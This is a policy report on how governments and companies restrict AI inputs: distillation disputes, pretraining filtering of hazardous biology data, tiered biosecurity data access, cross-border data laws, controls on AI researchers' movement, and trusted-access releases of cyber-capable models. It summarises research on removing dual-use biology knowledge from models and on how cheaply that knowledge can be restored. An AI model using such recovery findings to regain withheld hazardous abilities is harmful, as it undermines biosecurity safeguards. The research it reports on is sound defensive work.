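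The best reply is that the Chinese companies obtained the answers by wrongful means. SCSP calls authorisation the key distinction. It accepts distillation as a standard technique, but objects to using deception or getting around access controls to copy a competitor. Opening thousands of accounts with false names and stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the account holder does with the answers. The American developers also point to the missing safeguards, but that concern applies to any capable open-weight model without them, distilled or not.

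The argument about authorisation justifies punishing fraud, but the developers' terms of service also forbid honest, paying customers to use the answers to build competing models. Lambert recalls that American academics and developers of open models worried about these terms for years, although nobody took action against the smaller groups. To defend such a ban, an AI company has to explain why it may control how others use its model's answers for training when it denies publishers the same power over their articles.

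## Limits on training data, 2023 to 2026

Distillation takes training data from another company's model. Most training data comes from other sources, such as websites, books, laboratories and paid experts. Anyone who controls one of them has some influence over what a model can learn.

### Why data is a separate point of control

A frontier model gets its general ability from so much web text that no single document matters much, but a specialised ability can depend on far less text. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, learned basic French from the scraps of French quoted on some of those pages.

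Specialised biology models are fairly cheap to train, but the laboratory measurements they learn from are slow and expensive to make. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons?* that regulating the models would be difficult because more and more people can build them. Few laboratories can measure how mutations change a dangerous virus, so a government has a better chance of supervising those laboratories.

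Data on the open web, like published model weights, cannot be recalled, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Governments can therefore usefully restrict only unpublished data. Developers, however, can leave published data out of their own training, and several groups have tested how well that works.

### Language models trained without hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. They trained one on all the text and the others on versions filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help either a doctor or a weapon maker. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

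The filter had two steps. A program first flagged every document containing terms from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 documents about the subject. A small model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the flagged documents and keep those containing only harmless biology. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used the review only in the last stage of training, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of the strictest version's 9%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

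The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics than the unfiltered one, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. They showed no loss on general knowledge or common sense. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Retraining has to teach a filtered model the hazardous knowledge, which a model trained to refuse questions usually still has.

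These results concern factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon maker would need. It was also easy to score points on the standard test without that knowledge. The test offers four answers to each question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. The provider of a hosted model could even use this limit to serve everyone with one model, by connecting only trusted users to a database of the missing knowledge. Another idea, teaching the models false biology, worked badly and often raised their scores on hazardous topics.

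Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to recognise it.

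*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went beyond filtering by also suppressing medical knowledge during training. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

All these models are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier-scale model. Filtering also makes a model less useful in the filtered subject, even though its general test scores barely change. A vaccine researcher who downloads a model trained without virology data gets a worse tool than a developer who trained one with that data.

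### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of biological models adopted filtering early. Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of genetic code. Its developers left pathogens of humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users asked for the missing viruses. EvolutionaryScale left many viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3, which then did noticeably worse on viruses.

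In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions without some or all viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions for other proteins.

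Which proteins were excluded mattered more than how many. In models with 650 million parameters, excluding only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) hurt performance on viral proteins almost two-thirds as much as excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models made only 36% of that gain, but 99% of the corresponding gain for other proteins.

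However, the protection was not durable, because Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance with few resources. They concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. The models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to perform well on it and did not readily generalize from other families, which is encouraging for data controls. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to translate those results into an estimate of the risk of harm.

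### Biosecurity data levels

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 had to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University complained that there was no expert guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*). In February 2026, Bloomfield, Pannu and others published a proposal in *Science* for a five-level system for deciding this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels in more detail.

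| Level | Data | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of how animal viruses jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, plus traceable marks in the data |
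| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause illness or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more contagious, more severe or better at evading immunity than natural ones | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu, puts the restricted share of biological data at about 1%. The rules would cover only new data.

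At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send a program to run where the data is held, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Hospitals and health agencies already let researchers study patient records this way. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too, so the environment would need enough chips to train them.

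Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write the rules. Scientists would classify their projects before collecting data, a local or regional committee would check each classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying projects. Anyone refused access could appeal to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed these procedures partly in response to failings at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research and controls access to many human genetic records. Its committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have called some refusals arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Many NIH safety rules apply only to institutions the agency funds, whereas the proposed rules would also cover private companies.

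Open-science critics worry most that the controls would slow research in an epidemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that much of the early research on how the virus enters cells would have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but officials would have had to decide to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The genome would probably have been level 1, so the delay would have affected later measurements more than the first sequence. The objection is still strong, and a rule that suspended the restrictions automatically would answer it better than leaving the decision to a committee.

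The burden would also fall unevenly. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports concern for researchers in poorly funded laboratories, who depend on free tools to study disease. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared research environment but would let it charge users for running costs. Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a scientist who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward openly published code and models, and that few would give similar credit for a restricted release.

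Secrecy can also make risks harder to assess. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026), outsiders cannot easily tell what a model might be able to do when a company or state trains it on data that nobody else can inspect.

The proposal depends on the assumption that a model needs measurements, not only genetic sequences, to learn what makes a virus dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If larger models can do this in general, restricting new measurements will achieve little, because the sequences are already public. But good data linking a pathogen's genes to its ability to spread or cause disease is still scarce, so if the assumption is right, governments can act before most of the worrying data exists, which they could not do for model weights.

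Other American policies were meant to make scientific data easier to use. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. A Senate bill described in ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership* would put federally funded biological data into standard formats for training. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access both to fix this and to improve security. Scientists might accept an identity check more willingly if one check gave them access to many collections.

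### State limits on data crossing borders

Governments already restrict some data transfers, but mainly of data about people. The US Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025, limits transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies with close ties to them. It applies once the data covers more than a set number of Americans within 12 months.

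| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Certain other molecular data, such as records of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

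The rule applies to these records even if they are encrypted or have names removed. It bans sales of such data to the listed countries and almost any deal that gives them access to bulk genetic data. It permits most other contracts with suppliers, employees and investors if the American company meets federal security requirements. The rule covers some data about government staff and sites in any quantity. National Law Review's *The DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) observes that the programme applies ideas from export control to data.

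The department also considered AI models that memorise their training data. In one of the rule's examples, a company sells its Chinese parent access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on. The department treats the sale as evading the ban.

The rule exempts work done under federal grants, but NIH closed part of that gap in April 2025 by barring institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories, which hold genetic and health records from volunteers. The ban applied to institutions, so a Chinese scientist at an American university could still apply for access through the university. It did not cover NIH's open databases, such as its GenBank collection of genetic sequences.

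China requires official approval for large data transfers to any country. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information, such as medical records, about more than 10,000. Smaller transfers may need only a standard contract or a certificate. A company also needs an assessment to export "important data", which includes data that could threaten national security or public health. It may assume that its data does not fall into this category unless officials have said otherwise. These rules are separate from the controls on AI technologies that China proposed in October 2026.

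Chinese law requires a security review before genome sequences from more than 500 people can be sent abroad. A Shanghai hospital with 300 genomes would not need a review, but would still have to report the transfer and give officials a copy of the data. American law would bar a laboratory in the United States from selling the genomes of 300 patients to a company in Shanghai.

These laws protect privacy and may hinder espionage, but they hardly affect frontier language models, which learn mostly from public text. The US rule excludes openly available material, much as the export regulations exclude published software. It also excludes data about pathogens found in human samples, so it doesn't cover the measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues most want to protect. Its main effect on AI is probably in medicine, where Chinese and American developers can no longer easily train on data from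 patients in each other's countries.

### Websites, licences and paid experts

Private owners have restricted far more of the data used by language models than governments have. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks automated programs, known as crawlers, to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in widely used training sets. They found that between 2023 and 2024, owners put about 5% of the text in one such set, C4, off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the share was more than 28%.

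A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and offered websites a way to charge the crawlers. Blocking is stronger than a request, but it doesn't affect copies that developers have already made.

Owners with large collections can sell access instead. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI that year was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These payments help large publishers and platforms, and the biggest AI companies can afford them. Small publishers have little to bargain with, and the people who wrote Reddit's posts receive nothing from the sale. A new developer may have to pay for text that its established competitors collected for free. University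 researchers and web archives also lose access when a site blocks all crawlers to stop a few.

Developers also pay for new data. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire programmers, doctors and lawyers to write difficult problems, solve them and grade what models produce. A firm may serve several competing developers. Even if its contracts forbid it to resell a dataset, it learns which kinds of problem improve a model and can use that experience for its next customer. This helps a developer with money catch up without hiring the experts itself. Developers that can't afford these services may be tempted to copy the answers of a rival's model instead.

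A shared supplier also learns what each customer is working on. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive moved to Meta. Google, which had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, prepared to move its work elsewhere, and OpenAI ended its work with the firm. Scale's competitors gained customers, and Meta could not keep its rivals from buying similar data, because the experts who produced it were free to work for other firms.

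### Public datasets

Public datasets reduce the advantage of developers who can pay for data. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them for free. O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, used training sets made from its archive in their research on withholding data.

Common Crawl does not own the pages it copies, and their authors may object. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for free use. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, by then about two years old. A university can therefore build a respectable small model without copying anyone's work against their wishes.

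Free data helps everyone, including the largest companies, which have the most chips to train on it. It helps groups outside those companies more in biology, where a useful model can be small enough for a university to train. Biologists have shared sequences in public databases for decades, and Maiwald and colleagues took all the sequences for their protein models from such databases.

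## Limits on the movement of experts and know-how, 2018 to 2026

A developer can buy data, rent chips and still fail to train a good model, because much of the necessary skill belongs to people who have done it before. The American and Chinese governments try to influence where those people work and travel, and AI companies try to stop them from sharing what they know.

### What experts know that papers leave out

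Researchers know some things that they could publish but never do. A company may keep a training method secret, and hardly anyone publishes a full account of failed experiments. Other knowledge is hard to write down, such as a sense that a training run is going wrong before the measurements make it obvious.

Sociologists call this last kind tacit knowledge. The classic study of it, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. Physics Today quotes its definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

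The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the main difficulty. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that proved harder than the physicists had expected.

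Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than the American one, which had taken less than three years, even though they could learn from it. The Soviet Union had a spy's account of the American design, but tested its first bomb four years after starting a crash programme in August 1945. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and needed more than five years. Missing skill cannot account for the whole delay, because shortages of uranium and money explain some of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and any country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

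There is also contrary evidence from an American experiment in the 1960s. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified information. After about three years they had a credible design on paper, but nobody built it, so the experiment did not include the work that had surprised Los Alamos.

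Training a frontier model also involves a lot of unglamorous engineering. When Meta trained OPT-175B, hardware failures forced its staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta published the team's logbook, so others could read about some of this experience.

AI know-how spreads more easily than nuclear weapons know-how in several ways. A researcher can train a small model and learn from the result in an afternoon, whereas weapons designers could rarely test anything. People can also use training software written by experts that they could not have written themselves. And someone who downloads a finished model does not need to know how to make one, so restrictions on experts do not stop people from using weights already in circulation. The nuclear comparison fits best at the frontier, where a failed training run wastes millions of dollars and few people have experience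 at that scale.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known data on AI researchers' careers came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, compiled by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm. It covered researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives its main results.

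| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% |

The 2019 sample had 675 authors. Of those with a first degree from China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. People educated in China made up 27% of the researchers at American institutions, compared with 31% for people educated in the United States.

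The American share fell between 2019 and 2022 as China produced more researchers and more of them stayed there from the start. The fall does not mean that researchers were leaving the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed in the United States for at least five years.

To check whether this had changed, Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment looked up where the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in the 2019 sample were working in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)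 contrasted this with the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and growing anti-China feeling in Silicon Valley. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named in the summer of 2025 as the first hires for its superintelligence group were born in China.

The sample is only 100 people, and all of them were established in the United States before the pandemic and the harsher visa rules that followed. Their careers are therefore weak evidence of where someone finishing a degree in Beijing in 2026 will apply.

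In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined where DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked. They found career records for 271 of the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of these, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. That group included ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers. Eighty researchers had spent time at an American institution, and they were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. Most of them are now in China.

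Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, which they take as a sign that the United States has trouble keeping researchers. That inference is weak because they sampled DeepSeek's staff and collaborators, a group bound to include many people who had gone to China and to miss those who stayed at Google. Carnegie's figure of ten departures in 100 is better evidence of how often researchers leave. Johnston and Zegart's stronger result concerns the 145 researchers who never left China, since no American visa rule could have kept them from joining DeepSeek.

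### American controls on people

The deemed-export rule applies to a company's own staff, so an employer that sponsors a foreign worker for one of the main skilled visas must state on the form whether it needs a licence to share controlled technology with that person. The rule treats green-card holders like citizens. The rule has affected chip companies far more than AI laboratories, because published research is exempt and the control list had no entry for model weights except under the short-lived Diffusion Rule.

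In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two strongest models. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had exempted permanent employees of companies from trusted countries. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that a control on weights could keep some of the researchers needed to address the government's security concerns away from the models. If such controls lasted, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic and its American competitors to find it very difficult to recruit foreign experts, which would threaten the US lead in AI. A foreign researcher weighing job offers would have to consider that the government could suddenly end their access to their own project.

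Visa rules limit which foreign experts can study or work in the United States. In June 2018 the State Department began limiting visas for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics to one year instead of five. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. President Biden kept that ban, but in his 2023 executive order on AI he told officials to speed up visas for AI experts. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

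That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled workers, for people outside the United States. A frontier developer can easily pay this for someone it badly wants, but many universities and start-ups cannot, so foreign experts who do come are more likely to work for one of the largest companies. A rule that took effect in February 2026 also favours those companies by giving better-paid applicants more chances in the annual H-1B lottery.

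Criminal law applies after someone has taken secrets. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, a year after his arrest. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

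In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account and founded an AI company in China while still working at Google. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of employees could not be trade secrets.

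Ding began copying files in May 2022, more than three and a half years before the verdict. Prosecution may deter other employees, but by the time of a verdict, the methods in the files may be out of date or already in use elsewhere. Prosecution also depends on the records that copying files leaves. An engineer who tells a new employer from memory why a design failed may break a confidentiality agreement without leaving any evidence.

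### Chinese limits on travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, and it has extended these restrictions to private AI companies in stages. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans. By May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer.

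China extended the controls to families in September. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) described restrictions on the spouses and children of people whose work officials consider vital to state security. Some of these relatives need approval even for a short trip. According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* ("Afraid they'll all go to America?"), not everyone on the lists faces a complete ban, and it is unclear whether the family rule applies to all of them. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the government has published no list of names or criteria.

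China has published a narrower rule. Since 15 September, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, translation published by Sinocism) has allowed the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for this ban, although it limits some others to three years. The authorities must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could easily invoke the national-security exception in an AI case.

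Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, say that officials may not use this rule against someone solely because of their occupation or employer, and that it creates no general system of travel approvals. The rule therefore does not explain the approvals that Alibaba and DeepSeek staff reportedly need. Song and Guan still advise technology companies to check what departing employees know, particularly when someone is joining a foreign competitor or a whole team is moving abroad. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

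### Manus

The case of the start-up Manus shows how far the Chinese government will go to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a team. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision. The company had not trained its own frontier model, and when the agent launched in 2025, it ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. The company's main assets were its product and the people who had built it.

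Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would close its operations in China. Chinese officials responded that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 China's main planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

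On 27 April the agency prohibited the sale of Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta. According to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected the decision to deter other American companies from similar purchases and compared it to American export controls.

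Meta and Manus separated over the summer. In August Manus said it would delete data that some users had created since 29 December, to comply with rules in countries that AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) does not name. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was in talks to become the largest shareholder alongside earlier investors and management, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* ("China reportedly plans to lift travel ban on Manus founders"). By October Manus had raised more than $500 million and its founder, Xiao Hong, was free to travel, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) ("Manus raises $500 million after acquisition turmoil").

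In December the company was quietly rebuilding in Singapore. The Chinese government had kept it out of American ownership but had not brought it back to China. Other founders now know that moving to Singapore may not put a company beyond Beijing's control, at least while the founders remain Chinese citizens. They may decide to leave earlier, before they have a company that officials want to keep.

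During the same period, Chinese developers published the weights of strong models for anyone to download. It makes sense for the government to allow this but block the Manus sale if it mainly wants to keep the experts. A foreign company that buys a developer gets the team that would make the next model, not just the results of past work that it could download.

### Secrecy and contracts inside companies

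American developers have restricted know-how mostly by publishing less. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, data, computing and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months and had made it harder for staff to get approval to publish. DeepSeek continued to describe its methods in some detail, which is why Johnston and Zegart had so many authors to trace.

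Secrecy of this kind makes hiring more valuable, because a competitor's quickest lawful way to learn an unpublished method may be to employ someone who has used it. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Secret knowledge would not account for the full value of these offers, since a good researcher is also likely to have new ideas.

California law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set period. Most leading American AI laboratories are in California, so a researcher can leave one and start at another almost immediately. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still apply. The AI company xAI, for example, sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

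Britain and China allow non-competes. Google DeepMind reportedly paid some of its London staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year after leaving. Chinese law permits non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. After a year away, an AI researcher will have fallen behind, and rivals may have independently discovered the secrets the researcher knew.

Companies also restrict what their own employees can share with each other. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* described a system at OpenAI called "tenting", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance for it. This limits what a departing employee could pass on to a competitor. But researchers outside the project can't warn the team about mistakes they have already made themselves, or notice a safety problem. Employees also find it harder to judge whether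 the company's public statements about a model are true.

### Does restricting people slow a rival?

Restricting experts can slow a rival, but it can also push experts to join that rival. The usual cautionary example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials accused him of communist sympathies in 1950, took away his security clearance and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The delay may have made the secrets he knew less valuable, but he could still train engineers and run a large project.

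As a rough estimate based only on Carnegie's numbers, the United States would have lost far more than it gained by refusing entry to all 100 of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample. It would have prevented ten from taking American experience to Chinese institutions, but it would have lost the 87 who stayed, some of whom would have worked for Chinese developers instead.

Each researcher counts equally in these numbers, although some have much more influence than others. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in 2026. A supporter of tighter controls could argue that one departure like Yang's outweighs many ordinary ones. But no visa officer could have known in 2015 which student would found Moonshot, and a rule broad enough to exclude him would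 have excluded many of the others too.

Employers can also move the work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that limits on H-1B visas led American multinationals to hire more people in other countries, especially China, India and Canada. An AI company that cannot bring a researcher to San Francisco may open an office in Toronto, where American officials have less control over what the researcher learns and shares.

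Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that American restrictions risk weakening America's supply of talent more than they harm China. The argument is persuasive for broad limits on students, given how many have stayed in the United States, but weaker for limits on people with access to a particular secret, since Google could have given Ding access to fewer files without turning away any Chinese engineers.

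China has more to lose from open borders than the United States does. Many of its best researchers have moved to the United States and few Americans have moved the other way, so an exit control may keep someone who would otherwise have left for good. But it may also lead talented students to go abroad before they become important, because success at a Chinese AI company may mean asking permission for a family holiday. Bloomberg's report raised the same possibility.

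Controls on both sides may also change who moves. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by Li of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, suggests that elite researchers and founders may still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. Li writes that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning know-how that isn't written down. China's own travel limits affect the elite first, so Li's prediction fits the American rules better. If Li is right, papers and open weights will still move between the two countries, but fewer people in either country will have worked alongside those who made them.

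## Companies choose who gets the strongest models, February to June 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving different customers different versions of their strongest models. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. Trusted access is a form of the structured access that Shevlane proposed in 2022, but developers put more effort into finding out who the user is.

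The companies wanted to know who was using their models mainly because of security work. A request to find the flaws in a program may come from its owner or from someone planning to break into it, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that both may use the same words. A developer that blocks such requests to avoid helping attackers also turns away owners.

OpenAI had already faced this problem in biology. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in that field. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards got in the way of some legitimate researchers, and it offered selected institutions a less restricted service.

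### OpenAI verifies users, Anthropic withholds a model

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone could use the model, but it refused fewer security requests from people who had proved their identity.

Anthropic went further on 7 April, giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The recipients were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to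 fix such flaws before other developers had similar models. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse less security work, and said it would extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The next version followed in May, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said it was mainly more willing than the public model, not much more skilled. OpenAI's vetted users therefore got fewer refusals, while Anthropic's got abilities that it did not sell to the public.

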